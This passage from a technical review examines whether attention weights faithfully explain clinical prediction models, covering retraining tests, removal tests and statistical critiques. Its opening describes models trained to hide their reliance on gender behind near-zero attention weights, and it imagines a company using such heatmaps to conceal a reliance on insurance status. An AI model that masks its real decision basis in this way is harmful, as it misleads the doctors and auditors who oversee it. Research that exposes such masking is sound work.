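Pruthi and colleagues found two ways the models got around the penalty. The recurrent network copied information about gender into the hidden states of neighboring words. When the researchers set the pronouns' weights to exactly zero after training, the network was still right more than 99% of the time. A simpler model that could not move information between words fell to about 50% in the same test, so it had been using the tiny weights. It had compensated by enlarging the numbers that represent the pronouns. A weight of 0.01 on a value of 90 contributes as much as a weight of 0.9 on a value of 1.

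Three graduate students then judged from highlighted biographies whether gender had influenced each prediction. They said yes for 66% of predictions with the ordinary weights and for none with the manipulated ones, although both models relied on gender. They also rated whether the highlights captured what drove the prediction, on a scale of 1 to 4, and gave the ordinary weights 3.00 and the manipulated ones 2.67. Weights from an adversary like Wiegreffe and Pinter's scored only 1.00, because they were concentrated on a single uninformative word. Three judges are very few, but they agreed almost perfectly.

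The experiment shows that a low attention weight is no evidence that a model ignores an input. It does not show that the weights are misleading in ordinary models, which are trained without this penalty. The result matters most to hospitals when someone has a reason to make a model look good. For example, a company could train a sepsis model with the same kind of penalty on attention to insurance status, then present its heatmaps as proof that insurance doesn't affect the predictions.

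Contribution scores would reveal some cases where a model relies on an input despite giving it a tiny attention weight. In I-STraTS, the score aᵢ(w · zᵢ) includes the size of the embedding zᵢ, so enlarging zᵢ to offset a tiny weight aᵢ would leave the score as large as before. But an input with a score near zero could still affect the prediction by changing the weights on other measurements. In RETAIN, the order of visits similarly affects the prediction without appearing in any score.

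### Notes about hospital patients

The same group soon repeated its tests on medical text. In *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks*, Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace (2019) used the notes of MIMIC-III patients to predict readmission to intensive care within 30 days, death within a year, and 25 types of illness. They also predicted complications in 7,174 patients who had hip or knee surgery at Massachusetts General Hospital. The table gives AUROC and, in the last column, the average τ between gradients and the attention weights of an LSTM (a common recurrent network).

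| Task | Logistic regression | LSTM, no attention | LSTM with attention | Same LSTM, weights replaced | τ with gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.37–0.38 |
| Death | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.33–0.35 |
| Knee complications | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.38–0.49 |
| Hip complications | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.24–0.33 |
| Illness types | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

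Attention raised AUROC by 8 to 13 points, which brought the LSTM level with a logistic regression that ignores word order. Learned weights may not explain the whole gain, because the baseline LSTM had no attention layer rather than one with equal weights. Pruthi and colleagues tested both alternatives on an artificial task, copying a sequence of symbols. Accuracy was 84.1% without attention, 93.8% with equal weights and 99.9% with learned weights, so most of the gain came from giving the model access to every position. Clinical notes average thousands of words, and an LSTM without attention could easily fail to retain information from the early words.

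Jain and colleagues replaced the attention weights by taking the absolute value of each word's coefficient from the logistic regression and applying a softmax. A word therefore has the same score before the softmax in every note. They write that using these weights at test time did not degrade performance significantly in most datasets. The AUROC results support this better than the AUPRC results, which fell from 0.47 to 0.41 for death and from 0.58 to 0.48 for illness types. When they also used the replacement weights during training, AUROC was within 0.03 of the ordinary attention model on every task.

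The replacement weights are quite different from the learned ones but not arbitrary, since they favor words that predict the outcome. Their success suggests that several sensible ways of weighting a note work about equally well. The shuffled and adversarial weights better test whether arbitrary weights would also work, and Jain and colleagues report that predictions were unchanged in a significant majority of cases.

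This was also true of a simpler model that processed each word separately, although its weights correlated with gradients (τ of 0.55 to 0.89). Evidently, attention weights can rank words roughly by how much the model responds to them even when a different set of weights would give the same prediction.

### What carries over to vital signs

All of these experiments used text, although some of the texts described intensive-care patients at the hospital that supplied most of the vital-sign data. The same arithmetic applies to vital signs, so a model that reduces hundreds of weighted measurements to one predicted risk will usually have other weights that give the same prediction.

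The poor results for recurrent networks apply most directly to DeepSOFA, which also puts its weights on hidden states. They apply less to I-STraTS or the sepsis model of Rosnati and Fortuin, where the weights multiply separate measurements. The text models closest to those designs had weights that agreed best with gradients, and their predictions changed soonest when Serrano and Smith removed the highest weights. However, a model that weights separate measurements can still have many sets of weights that give the same prediction.

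Vital signs may be even easier to reweight than words. A heart rate at 2:05 p.m. is usually close to the one at 2:00, so swapping their weights barely changes the prediction. This instability would be harmless, since a doctor would draw the same conclusion from either heatmap. But JSD would reach its maximum if all the weight moved from one reading to the next. Tests on clinical time series therefore need a measure that treats neighboring times, and perhaps closely related variables, as similar.

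The tolerance of 0.01 is another problem when the outcome is rare. Near a risk of 50%, a change of 0.01 corresponds to a change of about 0.04 in the log-odds. But for a patient whose log-odds of sepsis are −6, a rise to −4.5 more than quadruples the odds while raising the risk only from 0.2% to 1.1%, which is within the tolerance. This may partly explain why Jain and Wallace could so easily replace weights in negative cases. In their film review, the original predicted probability was 0.01, and shuffling the weights changed it by a median of 0.006, more than half its value. Measuring the change in log-odds would avoid the problem.

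Comparisons with gradients are also less informative for time series. Yadav and Subbian (2025) report in *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* that methods based on gradients, or on hiding or shuffling inputs, often work poorly for intensive-care predictions when the target changes over time. A low τ would then show that two methods disagree, but not which is wrong.

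### A thousand versions of one model

Retraining avoids Wiegreffe and Pinter's main objection, because every set of weights comes from a model that learned to produce it. In *When Attention Fails*, Yadav and Subbian (2025) trained 1,000 versions of an attention-based LSTM on clinical time series, using different random starting values. The two tasks were predicting death and sorting patients into groups by severity. The attention scores for individual patients were significantly inconsistent across versions, and plots of the weights showed no steady focus on the same combinations of variable and time. Yadav and Subbian conclude that attention is an unreliable way to interpret such models for clinical decisions.

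If a hospital retrains its model on the same data with a new random initialization, a patient's heatmap may highlight different measurements even though nothing about the patient has changed. A doctor who had learned to read the old heatmaps could not tell whether the difference meant anything.

Yadav and Subbian also say that the inconsistency challenges the assumption that attention is faithful. That conclusion goes beyond the inconsistency itself and depends on why the versions disagree. If one version gives a patient a 20% risk of death and another gives 70%, their explanations ought to differ. It is more informative to compare versions that are equally accurate and predict about the same risk for the same patient. If their explanations still differ, at least three situations are possible.

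In one case, the models rely on different measurements, such as INR in the first and prothrombin time in the second. Both heatmaps can then be faithful. A test would confirm this, because a laboratory error in the INR would change only the first model's prediction.

In another, the models respond identically to every patient but divide the work differently between weights and values. Let x₁ be the lactate and x₂ the heart rate, both rescaled, and suppose two models compute the log-odds as follows:

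Model A: 0.8 × x₁ + 0.2 × 4x₂

Model B: 0.2 × 4x₁ + 0.8 × x₂

Both formulas equal 0.8x₁ + 0.8x₂, so a one-unit change in either measurement has the same effect in both models. Yet model A's heatmap ranks lactate far above heart rate, and model B's ranks heart rate far above lactate. Here the disagreement does reveal a fault in raw attention as a measure of importance. Contribution scores would be the same for both models because they multiply each weight by its value.

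The weights may also differ because they have little effect on the prediction. If a recurrent network's hidden states are nearly alike, as Mohankumar and colleagues found for discharge summaries, many sets of weights give almost the same prediction, so training from different random starts can produce different weights. Jain and Wallace's permutation test is well suited to detecting this, because shuffling the weights inside one of the trained models would barely change its predictions. The test cannot show what other weights a network would learn.

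Inconsistency across 1,000 models is compatible with any of these situations, or with a mixture of them that varies from patient to patient. Telling them apart requires tests within each model as well as comparisons between models.

The inconsistency does count directly against using attention to learn about the disease. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) warns against treating structures found in a language model trained on medical data as a definitive account of a disease unless they recur when researchers retrain the model from other random starts. Likewise, even if one model relied on lactate, its heatmap is not good evidence that lactate is an early sign of sepsis unless the pattern recurs in retrained models.

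### Consistent weights that miss the peak

Attention weights can also easily be stable without being faithful. A model whose attention weights are fixed at equal values will produce the same heatmap after every retraining, but it won't show which measurements influenced a prediction. Averaging the attention weights of 1,000 models would produce a more stable heatmap than any single model's, but the average may not describe how any of the models works.

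Akamatsu and Yamanaka (2026), in *When Attention Does Not Explain the Peak*, studied a less artificial case, a model that forecasts electricity demand in Panama. The model summarizes the past 168 hours and uses that summary as a query over the next 24 hours. The item for each future hour contains weather and calendar information but no demand. Each future hour receives a weight, and someone could easily assume that the highest weight marks the hour of the model's predicted demand peak.

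The check covered 31 days. The forecast put the peak at the right hour on 51.6% of days, with a median error of zero hours. The hour with the highest weight never matched the observed peak and missed it by a median of five hours, compared with about six for an hour chosen at random when the peak is at midday. The three hours centered on the forecast's own peak held only 1.11 times as much weight as they would have if all the weights were equal, so the weights were not concentrated there either.

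Yet the weights followed a regular pattern, with an average correlation of 0.83 between each day's weights and the mean over all days. The pattern also depended on the input. It nearly disappeared when Akamatsu and Yamanaka replaced the weather forecasts (actually records of the weather, used as if known in advance) with average values. Readers would be wrong about the peak even though the heatmap's regularity and response to the input gave them good reason to trust it.

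The figure of 0.83 comes from one trained model on different days, so it is not the converse of the result from the 1,000 clinical models. Akamatsu and Yamanaka also retrained their model with three random starts and compared the versions on 30 days. Each version was again consistent from day to day, with correlations of 0.79 to 0.89, but the median distance between the highest weight and the observed peak was 4.5, 6 and 1 hours in the three versions. In each, the forecast's peak was on most days closer to the observed peak than the highest weight was.

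None of this proves that the weights are unfaithful. The model uses a single set of weights to forecast all 24 hours, so the weight on 3 p.m. is not specific to the 3 p.m. forecast. Warm weather in the morning might also help predict demand in the afternoon. The forecast's peak times were no more accurate than repeating the previous week's, which suggests that the model could have learned them from past demand, an input these weights do not cover. Akamatsu and Yamanaka therefore reject the weights only as an explanation of the peak, and think they may still reflect how the model takes in weather information.

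The same misreading is possible in intensive care. The hour with the most weight in a DeepSOFA heatmap need not be the hour when the patient began to improve or deteriorate, and testing whether the model relies on that hour would not show whether the patient's condition began to change then. Weights can also be less useful at the bedside when they are similar across patients. If α in Rosnati and Fortuin's sepsis model grows towards the time of prediction in nearly the same way for everyone, it may faithfully describe how the model treats time, but it cannot explain why the alarm sounded for one patient and not for another.

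## How can removing measurements test an explanation?

An input-removal test removes measurements without changing the attention layer, so researchers can use it to compare attention weights with any other way of ranking the inputs. With hospital data, researchers can remove a measurement in several ways, which can lead to different conclusions about the same explanation.

### Two scores for one patient

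DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for language models, proposed two scores that researchers now also use for clinical models. Let m(x) be the probability that a model gives to its predicted class when it has the full input x, and let r be the inputs that the explanation ranks highest. Then

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

A model might predict a sepsis risk of 0.80 from all of a patient's data, 0.50 without the top-ranked measurements, and 0.74 with only those measurements. Comprehensiveness is then 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30, and sufficiency is 0.80 − 0.74 = 0.06. The explanation does well on both, because high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are good. But the scores don't measure each group's share of the risk. The other measurements still give a risk of 0.50, about seven times the share of patients with sepsis in the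 PhysioNet 2019 data, so they contain plenty of evidence too. If the model predicts that a patient will stay well, m is the probability of that outcome, and removing the right measurements should raise the risk.

Sufficiency is easy to misread because papers measure it in different ways. DeYoung and colleagues report a loss, so lower is better. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, test much the same property by removing the least important inputs first and reporting the accuracy that remains, so higher is better. The sign also matters. If the original prediction were 0.80 and the model predicted 0.90 from the top measurements alone, sufficiency would be −0.10. When lower is better, that counts as a better score than 0.06, even though the prediction has moved further from the original. A paper that reports only the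 size of the change would give 0.10, which is worse than 0.06.

Both scores depend on how many inputs the test removes. DeYoung and colleagues therefore remove the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% in turn and average the drops. They call the result the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

AOPC = [1 / (K + 1)] Σₖ [m(x) − m(x without rₖ)], for k = 0 to K

Here K is the number of steps, rₖ is the set of inputs removed at step k, and step 0 removes nothing. Suppose the drop of 0.30 came from removing the top 10% of our patient's measurements, and the other four drops were 0.05, 0.14, 0.38 and 0.45. AOPC is then (0 + 0.05 + 0.14 + 0.30 + 0.38 + 0.45) / 6 = 0.22. Removing other percentages would give a different AOPC for the same explanation.

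### Retraining on what is left

A model may fail on an altered input because it was never trained on anything similar. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, found that this effect can be very large. They took a network that recognized photographs with 76.68% accuracy and replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average color. Accuracy fell to 0.5%. When they trained new networks on photographs altered in the same way, accuracy was 63.53%. The altered photographs still contained most of the useful information, so the first network failed mainly because it had not been trained on photographs like them.

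Hooker and colleagues therefore proposed remove-and-retrain, which has four steps:

1. Train a model and use the explanation method to rank the inputs of every example, in both the training set and the test set.
2. Replace the top-ranked share of the inputs, such as 10%, with an uninformative value.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the altered training set and measure its accuracy on the altered test set.
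4. Repeat with larger shares, and several times for each share, because accuracy varies from one training run to the next.

A better ranking should make accuracy fall faster as variables are removed. Hooker and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 16 variables, only four of which were informative, using a ranking that put the 12 useless variables first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which made the worst possible ranking look good, but with retraining it did not fall until all 12 useless variables were gone. On photographs, integrated gradients and two other basic methods did no better than a random ranking, and often did worse.

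The drawback of retraining is that the final score describes a different model, as it does in a component ablation. *GANMEX* (2020) makes this distinction, treating AOPC as a measure of one particular model and remove-and-retrain as more of an indicator of whether a method finds the dataset's key features. Redundant measurements such as INR and prothrombin time can therefore make a faithful explanation fail the test, because the retrained model can switch from one to the other. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until a whole set of redundant inputs is removed.

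A fall in accuracy is more informative. If the original model had ignored the removed inputs, it would make the same predictions without them, so a model retrained without them should be about as accurate. A clear fall therefore suggests that the original model used at least some of those inputs, but not that the explanation's ranking of them is correct.

Meng, Trinh and colleagues (2021), in *MIMIC-IF*, used remove-and-retrain to compare explanations of models that predict death in MIMIC-IV, since nobody knows which measurements truly matter there. They had averaged each variable by the hour and filled the gaps from earlier and later readings, which makes a measurement harder to remove. If a patient had lactate tests only at 6 a.m. and 6 p.m., the morning result would also fill 17 other hours, and those copies would remain after the 6 a.m. cell was removed.

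### Three ways to remove a lactate test

Models that take irregular measurements directly do not have this problem, but testing them still requires a rule for removing measurements. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) compared three such rules on data from MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV.

| Rule | What stays in the record | Main weakness |
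|---|---|---|
| Delete the measurement | No result and no sign of the test | Mixes the effect of the result with the effect of the test |
| Use the population median | A test at the same time with a typical result | May contradict the patient's other measurements |
| Use the patient's nearest value | A test at the same time with the result of her nearest other test | Barely alters variables that staff measure often |

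Suppose the evening lactate was high, at 4.0, and we delete it before making a prediction at midnight. This removes both the value and the 1 in the mask. The time since the last lactate test rises from six hours to 18, and the day's count of lactate tests falls from two to one. The softmax also redistributes the deleted test's weight among the remaining measurements. Any of these changes could affect the prediction.

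Suppose deleting a test from the record lowers the predicted risk from 0.80 to 0.50. Deletion removes both the high result and the fact that someone ordered the test, so it cannot separate their effects alone. If we instead keep the test and change its result to a typical 1.5, the risk might fall only to 0.70. The high result then accounts for 0.10 of the drop, and the fact that someone ordered the test accounts for the other 0.20.

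Some explanation methods involve the same choice. Integrated gradients, for example, measures importance relative to a reference input. Yeo and colleagues note that a reference of zero measures how much it matters that the test was done, while a reference with the variable's median measures how much its value matters. They used the median because it scored better. Deletion is a poor match for the median version because it also removes the fact that the test was done, which that version leaves out.

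The rule for removing measurements can change which method scores higher. On one of the models, attention weights had an AOPC of 0.191 with deletion, compared with 0.112 for integrated gradients. When the median replaced the removed measurements, attention scored 0.085 and integrated gradients 0.100. When the nearest value replaced them, the scores were 0.053 and 0.060. One possible reason is that attention weights reflect which tests took place as well as their results, and both contribute to their score with deletion.

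Yeo and colleagues prefer to replace a measurement with the nearest value of the same variable because it is the most realistic substitute. This works well for a lactate test when the nearest other result is 12 hours away. But replacing the heart rate at 2:05 p.m. with the one at 2:00 changes almost nothing, even if the model relies heavily on heart rate. If a patient's heart rate is high all day, this test could suggest that the model does not use it. The method also cannot replace a variable's only reading, because there is no other value to substitute.

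Using the median avoids these problems but can produce impossible records. For example, a patient with a diastolic pressure of 125 might be assigned the median systolic pressure of 120, but systolic pressure is by definition the higher of the two. The model's response to such a record may reveal little about how it handles real ones.

In *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021) offer compromises for data on a regular grid, such as blurring a value with those around it or replacing it with an average over a time window. One version averages only current and past values, which suits an alarm that must sound before later values exist.

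### When the gaps reveal the outcome

Remove-and-retrain has another weakness, because the choice of which inputs to remove depends on a model that has already learned to predict the outcome. Rong and colleagues give the example of a task where a network must tell whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good explanation highlights the object, so the test blanks it out. A retrained network can still get the answer from the position of the blank, so accuracy stays high and the good explanation gets a bad score.

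They measured this leak on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Some networks received only a map of which pixels an explanation had ranked highest, without the pixels' colors. The best of these networks reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network given the full photographs.

The leak can be written in terms of mutual information, I, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Accuracy after retraining depends on how much the altered input x′ reveals about the class C. If M is the mask of removed inputs, then

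I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The first term is the information in the remaining values, which the test should measure. The second is the information in the mask. The third can cancel the second, but if the mask is obvious from the altered input, as when every removed pixel has the same conspicuous value, the third term is zero and the information in the mask has its full effect on the result.

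The same leak could occur with a sepsis model. Suppose its attention is highest on lactate for patients it predicts will develop sepsis and on heart rate for everyone else. Removing each patient's top variable leaves the first group without lactate and the second without heart rate, so a retrained model can predict sepsis from which variable is missing. Hospital records partly hide this signal, because a deleted lactate value looks like a test nobody ordered. A missing heart rate is much easier to detect, and many clinical models receive a mask marking the missing values as an input anyway.

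*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) describes a related problem in methods that train one network to select the important inputs and another to make a prediction from them. If the two networks learn together, the first can encode the prediction in its choice of inputs. The paper's check, EVAL-X, uses a separate network trained to predict from any subset of the inputs, so it has not adapted to the first network's encoding.

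Rong and colleagues reduce the leak by filling each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbors and a little noise, which makes the gaps hard to spot. They ranked eight explanation methods both by removing the most important pixels first and by removing the least important first. The two rankings were unrelated when removed pixels were filled with a fixed value (a correlation of −0.01), but the correlation rose to 0.61 with the better filling. The better filling also made the rankings with and without retraining very similar, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two orders of removal, so the researchers conclude that retraining is unnecessary.

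Nearby readings may predict a missing heart rate nearly as well as neighboring pixels predict a missing pixel, but they are a poor guide to a lactate result 12 hours from the next one. For hospital data, a useful safeguard would be to train a model on the mask alone, before and after the removal. The original mask already predicts death fairly well, so the warning sign is higher accuracy after the removal than before it.

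### Correlated measurements and frequent predictions

Deleting correlated vital signs one at a time can miss a model's reliance on them, even without retraining. Suppose a model predicts a higher risk if either systolic or mean blood pressure is low, and both are low in a given patient. Deleting either one leaves the prediction unchanged, so each has a comprehensiveness of zero, although deleting both would sharply lower the predicted risk. Removing related variables together solves this, but researchers should choose the groups before they know which choice favors their explanation.

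A model that updates its prediction through the day raises a different problem, because each prediction needs its own explanation. In their study of failure modes, Yadav and Subbian applied 14 explanation methods to a model that updates its prediction of circulatory failure every five minutes. A week's record has 465,696 cells (231 variables at 2,016 time steps), and most of the methods produce a separate map of those cells for every prediction.

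Yadav and Subbian compared the maps for two consecutive predictions during an episode of circulatory failure. The maps differed markedly, although a patient's state is unlikely to change much in the five minutes between them. Gradient-based methods put most of the importance on the current moment and almost none on the hours before it. There is no obvious way to combine the maps into one account of the episode. RETAIN's attributions were smoother but covered a narrow range, and the high ones tended to appear only after the failure had begun.

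Several methods that hide or shuffle inputs produced maps for a given moment that also reflected later measurements. Yadav and Subbian had built the model so that later data could not affect earlier predictions, so any importance given to later measurements cannot be faithful. A removal test can easily detect this error, since deleting those measurements must leave the prediction unchanged. The test should therefore start from one prediction, such as the 3 p.m. alarm, and treat only the measurements available by then as candidates.

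Yadav and Subbian favor methods that learn a mask for each patient, such as Crabbé and van der Schaar's Dynamask, because these methods' maps were smoother and often highlighted measurements before the failure began. This is weak evidence of faithfulness because they judged the maps by eye for two patients, and a method that penalizes sudden changes will produce smooth maps whether or not the model's predictions depend smoothly on time. On irregular records, Yeo and colleagues could not get ExtremalMask, the other learned-mask method in the study, to do better than chance. Dynamask's AOPC on one model fell from 0.252 when measurements were deleted to 0.034 when they were replaced with the nearest value.

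### Tests with a known answer

Researchers don't know which measurements are truly informative for a real patient, but they can generate data in which they do. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) did this in an early benchmark, *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*. They created series with 50 variables and 50 time steps, then raised the values in a known set of cells for one class and lowered them for the other. Because they had generated the data, they could replace removed cells with new draws from the original distribution, which avoids unrealistic inputs. They could also check what share of the highlighted cells were informative (precision) and what share of the informative cells each method highlighted (recall).

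The methods often found the right time step but then highlighted nearly every variable in it. In a hospital, this would mean correctly identifying 2 p.m. but marking every 2 p.m. reading as important. The methods with the steepest falls in accuracy in the removal tests mostly had the lowest precision and recall, so a steep fall did not mean that the ranking was right. The benchmark's answer key is imperfect too, since a model can classify a series correctly from only some of the informative cells.

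Ismail and colleagues proposed a remedy called temporal saliency rescaling. It scores each time step by how much the explanation changes when that step is masked, scores each variable within the important steps the same way, and multiplies the two scores. It substantially improved the saliency maps on the artificial data.

Crabbé and van der Schaar suggest that the methods did badly on the benchmark because they treat each time step as a separate input and ignore its context, which is why Dynamask uses neighboring values. Yeo and colleagues tried the rescaling on hospital data. With nearest-value replacement, it scored slightly higher than integrated gradients on all five of their models (0.063 against 0.060 on one), but with median replacement there was almost no difference. The large gain on artificial data has therefore not carried over to hospital data, perhaps because the artificial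 series have no missing values and no doctors deciding what to measure.

### Rankings that any explanation should beat

A score means little unless it is compared with the score of a random ranking. When DeYoung and colleagues tested a model that checks factual claims, attention had a comprehensiveness of 0.037, only slightly above the average of 0.034 for random rankings. The comparison should remove the same number of measurements under the same rule. On the model where Yeo and colleagues found an AOPC of 0.191 for attention, random rankings scored 0.006 when measurements were deleted, 0.022 when they were replaced with the median and 0.002 when they were replaced with the nearest value.

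Random rankings are easy to beat, so Hooker and colleagues also tested a filter that marks the edges in a photograph without using the network. The basic explanation methods did no better than this filter. For hospital records, ranking measurements by recency or frequency could serve the same purpose.

A recency ranking puts the latest measurements first. These are usually the most informative about a patient's current state, and a model may give them more weight for every patient, as α seems to do in Rosnati and Fortuin's sepsis model. An explanation could then beat a random ranking just by favoring the last few hours. To show that attention identifies something specific to the patient, a test should find that removing the measurements with the most attention changes the prediction more than removing the same number of the most recent ones.

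How often a variable is measured can affect the results in two ways. If whole variables are removed, those with the most readings lose the most data. In the earlier example of a full day, removing heart rate deletes 288 measurements and removing lactate deletes two, so a ranking that puts the most frequently measured variables first could do well for that reason alone. If single measurements are removed, a ranking that starts with the rarest clinical tests is a tougher comparison, because doctors often order those when they are worried. Deleting them removes signs of that worry, so this ranking could score well without any information about the model. Yeo and colleagues compared attention with random rankings but not with rankings by recency or frequency, so some of attention's lead under deletion may come from favoring recent or unusual measurements.

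## Do the measurements with the highest attention matter most?

In most clinical models researchers have tested, removing the measurements with the most attention worsens predictions more than removing random ones, though the effect ranges from large to almost nothing. The main evidence on vital signs and laboratory tests comes from Wang and colleagues, who retrained GARLIC and three older attention models on half of each patient's data, and Yeo and colleagues, who removed measurements from trained models without retraining them.

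### How GARLIC scores one measurement

In GARLIC, a measurement passes through several sets of weights on its way to the prediction. For each variable, the model averages the embeddings of the last few time steps, with a weight β on each. A learned matrix W, which the paper calls a graph, then mixes the variables. One attention layer combines the variables at each time step, a recurrent network reads the results in order, and another attention layer weights the time steps. To score a measurement, Wang and colleagues work back through these weights in three steps:

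1. They multiply the time weights A by the variable weights V to get a score for variable k at time t′: s(k, t′) = Σₜ A(t′, t) V(k, t).
2. They pass the scores back through the graph, so that a variable gets credit for what it supplied to the others, and use β to spread that credit over the time steps in each window: a(k, t) = Σⱼ β(k, t + j, t) Σᵢ W(i, k) s(i, t + j).
3. They take the credit that fell on a variable's empty cells, where the model had filled in a value, and divide it equally among the variable's actual measurements.

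The formula in step 1 credits time t′ with variable weights from every other time t. If the model gave lactate a high weight only at 6 p.m. and spread its time weights evenly, every hour would get the same lactate score. This may be a notation error, since multiplying the two weights for the same hour would avoid the problem. The printed formula for step 3 also differs from its description, because it puts the shared credit back into the empty cells.

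As described, step 3 favors rare tests. Suppose every hourly cell for heart rate and lactate has a score of 0.01 over 24 hours, and staff measured heart rate every hour but lactate only twice. The 22 empty lactate cells hold a total of 0.22, which is split between the two lactate tests, raising each from 0.01 to 0.12. Each heart rate measurement stays at 0.01, so each lactate test scores twelve times as high, even though the attention layers treated the two variables identically.

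In four example patients, Wang and colleagues found that rarely measured variables got disproportionately high scores per measurement. They call this natural, because each measurement of a rare variable provides a larger share of the information about it. But they also found that the total score differed little between variables. If that holds for most patients, a measurement's score depends largely on how often staff measured that variable, and the top half of a ranking will consist mostly of laboratory tests.

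The paper describes the scores as "fully consistent with the model's forward computation", which is too strong. The calculation leaves out the values that the weights multiply, so the scores have no sign. It also ignores how the recurrent network carries information forward in time, treating the summary for 2 p.m. as if it contained nothing from the morning. The scores also depend on a graph that changes when the team retrains the model with a different random seed. Wang and colleagues explain that many different graphs work equally well for filling in missing values, which is the graph's main purpose. That is a reasonable defense of the model, but a measurement's score could still change with the seed.

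### Keeping the best or the worst half

To test the scores, the team kept the top-ranked half of each patient's data, the bottom half or a random half, and trained a model from scratch on each version. They did the same with RETAIN, IMV-LSTM and DARNN, with each model ranking its own inputs. IMV-LSTM, by Guo and colleagues, keeps a separate block of its hidden state for each variable. DARNN is a recurrent network with one attention layer for variables and another for time. The table gives AUROC with the standard deviation over five seeds.

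| Dataset | Model | All data | Top half | Random half | Bottom half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhysioNet 2012 | GARLIC | 86.4 ± 0.9 | 85.6 ± 1.5 | 74.7 ± 6.1 | 71.1 ± 1.2 |
| | IMV-LSTM | 84.0 ± 1.3 | 76.2 ± 0.3 | 75.2 ± 5.2 | 70.1 ± 3.1 |
| | DARNN | 79.8 ± 1.4 | 73.9 ± 10.3 | 65.4 ± 13.2 | 67.2 ± 8.4 |
| | RETAIN | 83.1 ± 1.1 | 77.0 ± 1.1 | 72.9 ± 5.5 | 76.2 ± 1.2 |
| PhysioNet 2019 | GARLIC | 91.0 ± 0.8 | 88.0 ± 1.2 | 84.7 ± 2.5 | 82.5 ± 1.3 |
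| | IMV-LSTM | 84.8 ± 2.8 | 82.1 ± 1.7 | 76.3 ± 3.7 | 79.6 ± 0.9 |
| | DARNN | 74.4 ± 3.5 | 72.2 ± 4.3 | 69.9 ± 4.5 | 70.3 ± 6.2 |
| | RETAIN | 78.1 ± 2.2 | 74.7 ± 1.6 | 69.1 ± 5.3 | 73.3 ± 0.5 |

On PhysioNet 2012, GARLIC lost less than one point when given only the half of the measurements with the highest attention, and 15 points when given only the half with the lowest. So the top half contained information that the bottom half did not. On PhysioNet 2019, the gap between the halves was 5.5 points.

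On PhysioNet 2012, the half of the measurements that RETAIN ranked higher and the half it ranked lower were almost equally useful. This does not prove that RETAIN's scores were unfaithful, because the retrained model may have found the same information in redundant measurements. But the test gives a doctor no reason to think that the measurements RETAIN ranked highest were more informative than the rest. DARNN's results on PhysioNet 2012 vary so much between seeds that they show very little.

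For the three older models, the bottom half had a higher average than the random half in eight of 12 comparisons (three models, two datasets, and both AUROC and AUPRC). This is puzzling, because a random half should contain about half of the important measurements and therefore do better than the bottom half. Two conjectures could explain the result. The gaps left by a ranking, unlike random gaps, may reveal the outcome. A ranking may also remove whole stretches of a record and leave others intact, whereas random deletion breaks up every trend. In either case, it is better to compare the top and bottom halves with each other than with the random half.

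Even GARLIC's large gap has more than one explanation. If its scores favor rare tests, the bottom half consists mostly of routine vital signs, and the 15-point drop may mainly reflect the loss of laboratory results. Ranking measurements by rarity, without using attention, might produce a similar gap. Wang and colleagues did not try this or rank GARLIC's inputs by integrated gradients, so the test can't show whether attention found the important measurements better than another method would have. Because each model ranked its own inputs, differences between rows also reflect both the quality of the explanation and the quality of the model.

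### Two tests that are easy to misread

Wang and colleagues applied two statistical tests to these results for each combination of two datasets and two accuracy measures. GARLIC passed all eight tests, while the older models passed four or five.

The ordering test, Page's L test, checks whether accuracy falls in the expected order, from all data to the top half, the random half and the bottom half. For each seed, it ranks the four versions from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), multiplies each rank by the expected rank and adds up the products. L is the total across all five seeds. It averages 125 if the order is random and equals 150 if every seed matches the expected order.

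All three older models passed on both datasets, including RETAIN, even though its bottom half beat its random half on average every time. A model can still pass with this reversal because it lowers L only slightly. If the bottom half beats the random half in all five runs and everything else is in the expected order, L falls from 150 to 145, which gives a p-value of about 0.002.

A ranking no better than chance can also pass this test. Suppose the top, random and bottom halves finish in random order, but the full data always come first because losing half of the data worsens performance. L then averages 140, and the result is significant at the 0.05 level about four times out of five. RETAIN's p-value of 0.013 on PhysioNet 2012 corresponds to an L of 141, so it is no evidence that RETAIN's ranking was better than chance. GARLIC's p-values correspond to an L of 148 or 149, which a chance ranking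 would reach less than 1% of the time. A fairer test would leave out the full data and compare only the top, random and bottom halves.

The other test was for equivalence between the top half and all the data, and Wang and colleagues set its margin at five points for AUROC and ten for AUPRC. Five points is a wide margin in this field. GARLIC led its closest competitor by 1.5 points on PhysioNet 2012 and by one point on PhysioNet 2019, and the paper presents both as improvements. With a margin of two points, GARLIC would have failed the test on PhysioNet 2019, where it scored three points lower with the top half than with all the data.

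With only five seeds, the result also depends heavily on how much the runs vary. In the top-half test on PhysioNet 2019, AUROC fell by 2.7 points for IMV-LSTM, 2.2 for DARNN and three for GARLIC. Only GARLIC passed, despite the largest drop, because its results were more consistent. The AUPRC margin is even looser for weak models. DARNN's AUPRC there fell from 20.9 to 17.1, almost a fifth, yet this was the most significant equivalence result in the comparison.

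### Several rankings inside one model

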